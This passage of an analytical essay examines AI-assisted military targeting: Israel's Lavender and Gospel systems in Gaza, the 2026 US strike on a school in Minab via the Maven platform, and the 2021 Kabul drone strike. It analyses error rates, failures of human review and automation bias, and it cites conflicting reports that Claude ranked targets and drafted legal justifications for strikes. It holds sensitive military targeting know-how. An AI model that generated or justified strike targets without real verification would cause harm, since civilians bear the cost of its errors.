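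In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article in an Israeli outlet, Neustein (2026) defends the use of Lavender as inevitable. According to a summary by the news site Lebanon24, she argues that Israel had hostages to recover, allies pressing it to finish quickly and an army of reservists that it could not keep mobilized for years. She also reportedly argues that checking every target by hand would have taken too long and might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. Whether the need for speed justified using Lavender depends on how many people the program wrongly marked as militants.

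It is not clear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. B. spoke of thousands. Another officer, E., said that the army stopped the mass bombing of junior suspects after only a week or two to save munitions. But approval to rely on Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and a third source said that the tracking system did not include everyone on them until some weeks later. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the number marked should not be read as a number of strikes.

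### The review of 20 seconds

B. said that once the army had approved the lists for general use, he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. At 20 seconds each, one person working a 40-hour week could review all 37,000 in just over five weeks. Each strike still needed an estimate of collateral damage, but the officers said that nobody had to look at the intelligence behind the score.

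This check can detect when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not when he has given it to his son, his brother or another man. B. said that handovers to other males caused most of Lavender's mistakes. A male police officer or civil defence worker would also pass the check.

### What the 10 per cent means

The army tested Lavender before relying on it. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected and found it about 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Most later accounts repeat the corresponding error rate of 10 per cent.

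Everyone in the sample was already on the list, so the 10 per cent figure estimates the false discovery rate, the share of people on the list who were wrongly marked. Applied to all 37,000 people listed, it means that Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700. The figure cannot be the false positive rate, the share of civilians who were wrongly marked. Israel put Hamas's membership at roughly 30,000, which leaves about 2.27 million of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Wrongly marking 10 per cent of them would have put 227,000 civilians on the list, six times its actual length. With 3,700 errors, the false positive rate is only about 0.16 per cent.

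The estimate of 3,700 is uncertain for several reasons, and sampling error is the least important. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 of them were misidentified, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

The threshold matters more, because the sample reflects the threshold in force when staff drew it. Suppose the list held 20,000 people at that time, 10 per cent of them civilians, and officers later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, 30 per cent of them civilians. The longer list would contain 7,100 civilians, or 19 per cent, but the army would still be quoting 10 per cent.

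Even a large sample cannot reveal an error in the definition that the reviewers apply. Suppose they examined 300 people and accepted 270 as correct, but 60 of the 270 were police officers and civil defence workers who did no fighting. If the reviewers counted such people as Hamas operatives, as the training data reportedly did, they would record an error rate of 10 per cent. Under the law, the rate would be 30 per cent, or 11,100 people on the full list. +972 does not make clear which definition the reviewers used. It says they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which could include a ministry clerk, but elsewhere describes the errors as people outside the military wing.

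Reviewers could also have overcounted Lavender's mistakes, if they included real fighters because they found too little evidence about them. The check took place before the strikes, so it could not detect a phone that changed hands after the check.

### The Gospel

The Israeli military has spoken more openly about the Gospel, its program for recommending buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes an official statement of 2 November 2023 saying that the system helps "to produce targets at a fast pace". In the same statement, a senior intelligence official said the system allowed precise strikes that did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

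The military says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day. In 2014 the rate was between 103 and 122 a day. A source who had worked in the army's target-production unit told +972 Magazine that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that its AI system, the Gospel, reduced civilian casualties, but also cites critics who called the system unproven at best.

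Software was only one cause of the faster pace. Of the 2,687 targets the air force bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were what the army calls power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such strikes said there was always some link to Hamas, perhaps half a floor of the building, but the real aim was to put pressure on the population. The air force said each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. Even a perfectly accurate program would have selected these buildings if its users accepted half a floor as enough to make a building a target.

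### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejects much of the officers' account. In its fullest answer, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not contain a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in Israeli orders.

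In the same statement, the military says commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It says most of its munitions are precision-guided, and aircraft computers calculate the release point for the others. It also says Hamas places its fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools. The military "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says its legal policy, under which members of an organized armed group are lawful targets, did not change during the war. It told +972 that its programs are auxiliary tools that assist officers.

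The accounts may conflict partly because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if staff ignored the directives or if commanders treated the check of a target's sex as verification. The legal policy could also have stayed the same while the army began bombing the homes of junior members it had previously left alone. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture. The army may have stopped using the program he described, or it may not regard a ranking as an identification as long as an analyst makes the final decision.

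*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems, though the evidence suggests that the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and rough approximations.

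| Claim | Basis | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and analysts use it | The military's own statements | Confirms it, but calls it a database |
| Unit 8200 had a program that ranked people by likeness to known militants | A recorded lecture by one of its officers | Denies using AI to predict who is a militant |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that there was a kill list |
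| Officers lowered the threshold to obtain more targets | One unnamed senior officer | No specific answer in its statement to the Guardian; says commanders assess each target individually |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One unnamed source from the project | No specific answer in the same statement |
| The only human check was that the target was male | Several unnamed officers | Says analysts verify every target independently |
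| About 3,700 people were wrongly marked | Inference from the sample check and the size of the list | Denies the premise |

### The database of the dead

A second set of figures comes from +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. It describes a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The names reportedly came from the groups' own documents. By May 2025 the army had recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. Subtracting the 8,900 leaves 44,100 people, or 83 per cent of the deaths.

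The military confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the journalists' figures in its first reply to them, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect and gave no others.

*How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) presents objections by Salo Aizenberg of the media-monitoring group HonestReporting. He argues that the ministry's total includes natural deaths and people whom Hamas killed, and that the database leaves out Hamas's political wing, members of smaller armed groups, recruits who joined during the war, and fighters whose bodies nobody identified. The objection about the political wing is weak, because the ICRC considers politicians civilians unless they also have a combat function. The other omissions are real, and +972 Magazine itself acknowledges that the database probably undercounts dead fighters. It adds that the ministry's total is probably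 too low as well.

To reconcile the database with Israeli officials' claims, these objections would have to account for thousands of missing fighters. In December 2023 an Israeli spokesman claimed that two civilians had died for every militant. For that ratio to hold among 53,000 dead, the database would have to be missing nearly as many fighters as it records. For the one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024, it would have to be missing about 17,600, twice the number it records.

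In a January 2026 briefing, the military accepted a total of about 70,000 deaths and put the number of Hamas members among them at around 25,000, according to The Jerusalem Post, which would mean 64 per cent of the dead were not Hamas members. A spokesman then said the briefing did not reflect official data, and Israel Hayom's *Senior IDF officer's citation of Hamas casualty figures triggers global media storm* (2026) reported that Israel would soon publish its own figures. Health officials in Gaza put the toll at 74,790 by 28 November 2026, according to Qatar News Agency's *Death Toll from Israeli Aggression Against Gaza Rises to 74,790* (2026).

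None of these percentages measures misclassification, since they include relatives who died beside a correctly identified fighter and people whom ground troops shot. Even if Israeli forces had killed all 3,700 people whom Lavender supposedly marked in error, they would make up 8 per cent of the 44,100. If five relatives had died with each of them, the errors would account for about half. The true share depends on how many of the 3,700 the army attacked, and where. The column in The New York Times holds the people who set the limits on civilian deaths responsible, and describes Lavender more as a reflection of Israel's war aims than as a malfunctioning machine. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) gives the software a larger role, arguing that it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

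The military could also use the database to test Lavender, though no such comparison is public. The names in the database reportedly come from membership records instead of scores, so the military could check how many of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged also appear there. Any recruits missing from the records would make some correct flags look wrong, and being listed as a member does not prove that someone had a combat role. The comparison would still be much stronger evidence than a check of several hundred people in the second week of the war.

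Reports from the field did not reliably show whether the people killed were militants. An intelligence source who accompanied ground forces told +972 Magazine that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The magazine also reports that a battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 Palestinians it had killed as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. The commander of Unit 8200 circulated a daily graph of militants killed, known as the war dashboard, as a measure of the army's success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said that this way of measuring success led the army to lie about how many militants it had killed.

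## Human checks under time pressure, and the strike on the school at Minab

The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had little chance of catching an error. But the argument's third premise is that human review in general lets through too many errors against civilians, even when lawyers, imagery specialists and several levels of command take part, so it needs more support than this example. The US military had such a process in February 2026, and it did not prevent a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab.

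### How a check fails

Software that drafts a target list in minutes does not shorten the check each target needs, so total checking time still grows with the number of targets. In a hypothetical example, 20 analysts have two 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, which gives them 480 working hours, or about 29 minutes per target. If a proper check of one building takes two hours (finding recent images, searching public records, asking a regional specialist), they can check 240 targets and have no time left for the other 760.

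Even with unlimited time, reviewers cannot find an error if everything they consult repeats it. Suppose a target list contains 100 civilian buildings by mistake, and five reviewers check each file in turn. Each reviewer catches half of the remaining mistakes that left a clue in the file. If every mistake left a clue, about 3 of the buildings remain on the list after all five reviews. If 40 of the files contain no clue, those 40 buildings remain, along with about 2 of the others. A sixth reviewer would catch about one more mistake, but reviewers with an outside source that showed what was in the buildings could catch most of the 40.

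Reviewers also risk little by agreeing. If 95 of every 100 targets are valid, someone who approves them all without reading the files is right 95 per cent of the time. Rejecting a target requires reasons and causes delay, and an officer who lets a real missile launcher escape may have to explain it the same day. A wrong approval may not be discovered for months, if ever, and by then a dozen people share the responsibility. In terms of the threshold rule, the reviewer personally bears far more of the consequences of a miss than of a misclassification.

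Finally, the people at each stage may assume that those at the stage before have checked the target. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA gave the US military targeting data for a building it believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times (2026) attributes the error, which did not involve AI, to outdated maps and poor tradecraft, and adds that the military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

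### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. Two experiments with military settings tested how people respond to advice.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to say whether one of them, shown again without its mark, was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in about 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. They also became more confident when it agreed and less confident when it disagreed.

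Giving in to a robot that disagrees at random can make a person less accurate. If someone judges 120 images and gets 84 right (70 per cent), a robot that disagrees half the time contradicts 42 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. If the person gives in two times out of three, 28 right answers become wrong and 12 wrong answers become right. The number of right answers falls from 84 to 68, or about 57 per cent. The new errors include both civilians marked as enemies and enemies marked as civilians.

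Deferring to the robot did harm because its advice was worthless. If it had been right 80 per cent of the time, a person who was right 70 per cent of the time would have done better by always following it. The experiment is therefore evidence that people give too much weight to bad advice, but it is not a reason to ignore an adviser that is usually right. The participants could also check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a brief image. A targeting staff can look at the image again, ask for another one, or consult a lawyer, and its members have training that the participants lacked.

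In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested who defers to AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received suggestions from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and the researchers varied how competent they made the adviser sound. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also mattered. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more likely to defer to AI than no course would. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

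Neither experiment covers a file that passes through several offices, where a wrong entry can gain authority at each stage. In the 2025 HCSS policy note, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that armed forces have underestimated how much decision support systems affect their decisions. She attributes this to the assumption that errors in such systems are not critical because people will correct them. Her argument is legal and conceptual, and she does not measure how often people fail to correct an error. She also acknowledges that the same tools can help protect civilians.

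### A military building that became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. Military Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

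Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families, mostly from the Baluch minority. According to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, more than 30 schools in Iran have the same name and serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Who the pupils' parents were and what the school taught do not affect whether the building was a lawful target.

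At least one American analyst had noticed the conversion by 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the main target database or the people who developed targets from it. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder, drawing on an earlier Los Angeles Times report, writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is years late in replacing it with an automated system, and that the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times but never updated its entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

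The DIA's entry therefore still labelled the building as a military target when the agency passed it to US Central Command, which ran the war. Analysts are supposed to check old entries against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials instead used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from early 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already shows the painted walls and a football pitch. The officials may have had older or poorer images, or they may have seen the changes without recognizing them as signs of a school.

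The no-strike list could have stopped the attack if the school had been on it. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Secretary Hegseth shrank the office.

### From the target list to the strike

In September 2026, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry described how the entry led to a strike. The Los Angeles Times published their account in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, the text of an investigation that NDTV credits to Bloomberg. In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The order left less time to finalize targets and,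 the officials said, created a sense of urgency among the staff.

The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The New York Times reports that the DIA had historically given it a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. A sudden change in priorities may therefore have sent planners to a part of the database that few people had kept up to date.

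Staff fed the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list and working out how each target served the operation's objectives had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven. The platform now came between the original intelligence and the later reviews. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information about a target, but they could not explain why they expected this.

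At least three further checks could have exposed the error. One was vetting, which The Decoder describes as optional under US doctrine. However, one former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone began vetting for Minab.

Reviewers would also normally have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to the former officials who spoke to Albergotti. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel and find the changes. But someone first had to notice an anomaly, and a reviewer who saw only one old picture had nothing to compare it with. Nobody has established whether reviewers asked for this comparison for Minab.

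The third check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map where civilians are around a target and look for ways to strike it that endanger them less. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. No team of specialists reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the command had chosen not to involve the specialists in planning. The officials do not know whether specialists would have raised questions about the building, and a specialist who relied on the same database might have found nothing wrong.

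Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a Saturday and a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closed. The Associated Press describes a father who collected his 10-year-old son and went on to a supermarket, where he heard the explosions ten minutes later. Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. According to the officials, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

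The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. Iranian state media put the toll at 168. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and firefighters, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

### Competing accounts of the cause

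In March, former military officials told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. Officials who had reviewed the military inquiry's preliminary findings gave The New York Times a similar explanation. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, but the officials thought this unlikely. In September, officials involved in the full inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

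| Who | Main cause given | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials, March (Albergotti) | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | None in the error, and AI might have caught it |
| Officials briefed on the preliminary findings, March (The New York Times) | Outdated DIA data that nobody verified | Unlikely to have caused the error |
| Officials involved in the full inquiry, September (Los Angeles Times) | Outdated intelligence, compressed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff, overreliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to catch stale data |
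| Palantir, September (Los Angeles Times) | None, but it says that it is not responsible for the underlying data | No evidence that its software was at fault |

The March and September accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. All of them trace the error to an old entry that people had created and failed to correct. Albergotti argues that software could have caught the conversion. According to the September account, one reason nobody corrected the entry was that some staff at Central Command thought the software was already looking for such problems.

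This is a form of automation bias in which people overlook a problem because the system hasn't warned them about it. It could have occurred without Maven giving wrong advice about the school, if an officer took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound.

A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if the staff misunderstood its product. The company has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind targets.

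The September account is the most detailed, but it comes from unnamed people who were limited in what they could disclose. Several later articles, including NDTV's, repeat it, so they do not independently confirm it. Some of the people who speak about the strike also have interests to protect. Officers who approved the target may find it easier to blame the software than to admit that they did not look, and Palantir has a contract to defend. The full report might settle how many people relied on Maven and what they thought it checked.

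### The UN finding and the American response

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission of independent experts in 2022. On 17 September 2026, the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. Central Command denies striking Lamerd. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), which reproduces the UN's summary, describes the Minab school as "clearly identifiable".

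The experts concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. That is accurate if it means that US forces aimed at the building, but the mission found that they were reckless, not that they knew it was a school. It defined recklessness as "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and going ahead, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

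The mission based this conclusion on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The conclusion does not fit easily with a US official's statement to the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know a school was there. Both can be true, because a planner who knows that an image is seven years old may be aware of a risk without knowing what has changed. But a planner who believed that others, or Maven, had checked the entry might not have been aware of any substantial risk. The failure would then look more like negligence, and the mission explicitly said that it went beyond negligence. The mission's conclusion therefore depends largely on what particular officers knew about the age of their data.

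A Reuters article in The Straits Times also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The UN's summary does not mention this. If it is correct, someone should have verified that intelligence as well as the old database entry.

The White House replied that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in this conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither response, as Gulf News reports them, addresses how anyone verified the building. In March President Trump had blamed Iran for the strike without evidence, and in July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. A senior administration official told reporters for the September investigation that "The United States does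 not target civilians", which does not address a charge of recklessness.

The Pentagon says its investigation is still under way, although officials involved described it as all but complete for several months. Central Command ordered the inquiry into its own strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, people familiar with the matter said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No final decision had been made, and draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force the report's release.

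### What Claude did in the campaign

Reports conflict on what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven at the start of the war. According to The New York Times, it did not directly create targets, but helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents, and writes that language models cannot yet make targeting decisions. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets semi-autonomously by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

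Some of this disagreement may come from confusing the model with the platform around it. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that "the software" generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, but "the software" could mean any part of Maven. The Decoder's figure is also suspiciously close to the number of targets that US forces hit that day, and some of those, like the Minab compound, came from lists that analysts had built up over years. Still, ranking targets and identifying points of interest can influence what gets attacked, even if an officer formally creates each target.

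None of these accounts links Claude to the entry for the school. But if the model did draft legal justifications, it could have weakened a check without making any error of its own. A draft based on the database would have described the building as a naval facility, so a lawyer reading it would have seen the old label repeated in fluent legal prose. Whether this happened at Minab is unknown. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation.

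### Which failures came from haste

No public evidence shows that a machine misclassified the school. The building was already labeled as military when staff entered it into Maven, and the software's recommendation kept that label. Maven may have moved the building up the list, since it was one of the recommended first-day targets, but that would have changed its priority, not its classification.

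The oldest failures did not come from haste either. The analyst's note had gone unseen for about seven years, and the database had been out of date for even longer. Staff reviewed the entry in peacetime, when they had more time than in February 2026, but did not correct it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the file.

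Yet the school's website and the commercial images were available to anyone, and a search outside the file might have taken minutes. Here the pressure for speed probably did matter. Officials say that the deadline left less time to finalize targets, and that planners left out the civilian harm specialists, who might have asked who used the building. Speed probably also explains part of the dependence on Maven, because trusting the platform to find stale data saves the time of looking for it. The staffing cuts, however, reflected Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, according to a former Pentagon official. That emphasis is a choice about priorities more than a response to a deadline.

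The argument that a fast pace preserves surprise, and so protects American forces, is weaker for a building that had been on the same block for years than for a missile launcher. A launcher that survives the first night may fire the next morning, and an enemy who has time to disperse is harder to defeat. The building's occupants could have left during another day of checking, but the building would still have been there. In comments to Bloomberg, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew a related distinction between targets that appear during combat and those planned in advance. She said that a rush to hit the latter "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country chooses when to start the operation.

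The strike is strong evidence that several layers of review can all miss the same error, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. More than 1,000 targets went through the process for the first day alone, and the public does not know how many wrong entries reviewers removed or how many other mistakes they missed. A force that removed 50 wrongly listed buildings and missed one would have a very different review process from a force that removed none, although both would have bombed the school.

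## Whether AI misidentifies civilians more often than people do

The argument's fourth premise is that armed forces using AI hit more civilians than they would without it. The strike at Minab cannot show whether this is true, because the building had already been mislabeled for years when staff entered it into Maven. Testing the premise requires knowing how often people misidentify civilians with and without software. There is some evidence about the rate without software, but very little about the rate with it.

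### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone hit a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed three men and seven children, all civilians. One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organization, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). American staff had mistaken his car for a bomb and his containers of water for explosives.

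The official accounts describe people, not software, drawing that conclusion. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained how at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days before the strike, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, US forces received over 60 reports of further threats, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

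At 8:52 a.m. such a car stopped at a compound that analysts linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and a man there handed over a bag. Up to six drones were watching the compound, and the team followed the car for the next eight hours. At 9:35 it reached a building containing a charity's office, where the men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, the team received intelligence that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon men loaded the car with items the team judged to be explosives. The team fired at 4:53 p.m., when the car had parked about three kilometres from the airport.

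The suspicion about the compound seems to have been correct, since militants fired rockets from it at the airport the next day. The team's mistake was to infer too much from one visit to it. What they saw afterwards should have added little evidence, because aid workers also carry bags and jugs. But someone who already believed the car was a bomb could take each stop as confirmation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

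McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike" but also said the team had no time to study the car's usual movements over a longer period. Both statements can be true, but the team had more than seven hours to find out who used the building where the car stopped at 9:35. Longer surveillance would have helped only if someone had been looking for evidence that the driver was harmless.

### How often people make this mistake

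Said advised against generalizing from a strike carried out quickly and under high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account still raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

Figures from CNA, an American research organization that has analysed civilian harm for the US military, support those doubts. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

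"About half" is the share of civilian harm caused by misidentification, so it can't be compared with Lavender's 10 per cent, which is an error rate. If 20 of 200 strikes harm civilians and misidentification causes half of those, people misidentified civilians in 5 per cent of the strikes. If only 2 of the 200 harm civilians, the error rate is 0.5 per cent, even though misidentification still causes half of the harmful strikes.

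The figure also omits errors that nobody discovers. US officials defended the Kabul strike for almost three weeks, although it took place in a capital city where journalists were present. A farmer killed in a remote valley may stay in the records as a fighter.

The human error rate also varies. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes how CNA monitored the harm rate in Afghanistan, defined as the share of all strikes that harmed civilians. New orders on air strikes and checkpoints, based on an analysis of past incidents, helped to reduce civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. When rates for several types of operation worsened in January 2011, CNA alerted the headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. A harm rate can therefore change considerably without any change in technology. Lewis and Ilachinski add that it also depends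 on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians.

### Why AI might reduce the errors

Lewis and Ilachinski make the most detailed case that AI could protect civilians. They start with the ways forces have harmed civilians and look for software that could address each one. A crew that concentrates on its target can miss people who walk into the area, so a detector could watch the surroundings and raise an alert. Analysts who follow a car through traffic may lose it and start following a similar one, so a program could warn them of the switch. Software also doesn't tire over a long shift of watching a screen.

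The Kabul strike is a test case. The team thought the courtyard was clear, but staff who later reviewed the footage found partly hidden figures moving in it. An alert about them might have persuaded the team to wait, but it would not have corrected the belief that the car was a bomb. A team that expected the bomb to explode at a crowded airport might have fired anyway. A warning about switched vehicles would not have helped, because the team had followed the same car all day.

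Another gap that Lewis and Ilachinski identify matters more for misclassification. Analysts study a suspect's movements for signs of a threat, but no parallel process checks whether he visited places that suggest he is not one. A program that compared the car's stops with a list of aid offices could have identified the charity that morning.

Some lawyers argue that the legal duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use new technology such as AI, if it gives planners more information (cited in Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). On that view, an army might be at fault if it had software that could recognize an aid office and did not use the software.

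Software could have done only so much in Kabul. Marguiles notes that the inspector general partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video, and a detector cannot find a child who is indistinguishable in the footage. A scoring program might also have repeated the team's mistake, because a visit to a suspect compound, the right model of car and a well-timed intelligence report would all have raised the score.

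Defence officials usually make a more general claim. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that people always make the final decision to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also reports his estimate that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That is evidence that the tools are fast, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were more accurate. Lewis and Ilachinski themselves saw no armed force buying technology mainly to protect civilians. They point out that even precision weapons do not protect a civilian whom the attacker has mistaken for a target.

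### Why AI might add to them

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that AI, as armed forces now use it, endangers civilians because programs are fielded faster than anyone can test them and test data from one war may not be valid for the next. Human Rights Watch accepts that the law requires only feasible precautions, but argues that a force that attacks too fast to verify its targets cannot excuse itself by citing time pressure it created. It also warns that automation bias is hard to correct when the screen does not show how weak the underlying data are.

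A shared program can also spread one mistake more widely than a person can. A model that confuses well-drilling rigs with rocket launchers makes that mistake for every unit that uses it, on the same day, while an analyst with the same confusion gets only his own files wrong. If a second unit consults the same model, it will appear to confirm the error.

This case rests on legal reasoning and documented practice in places such as Gaza. Neither it nor the opposing case includes a measured comparison between people working with AI and people working without it.

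### Why the tool might matter less than the command

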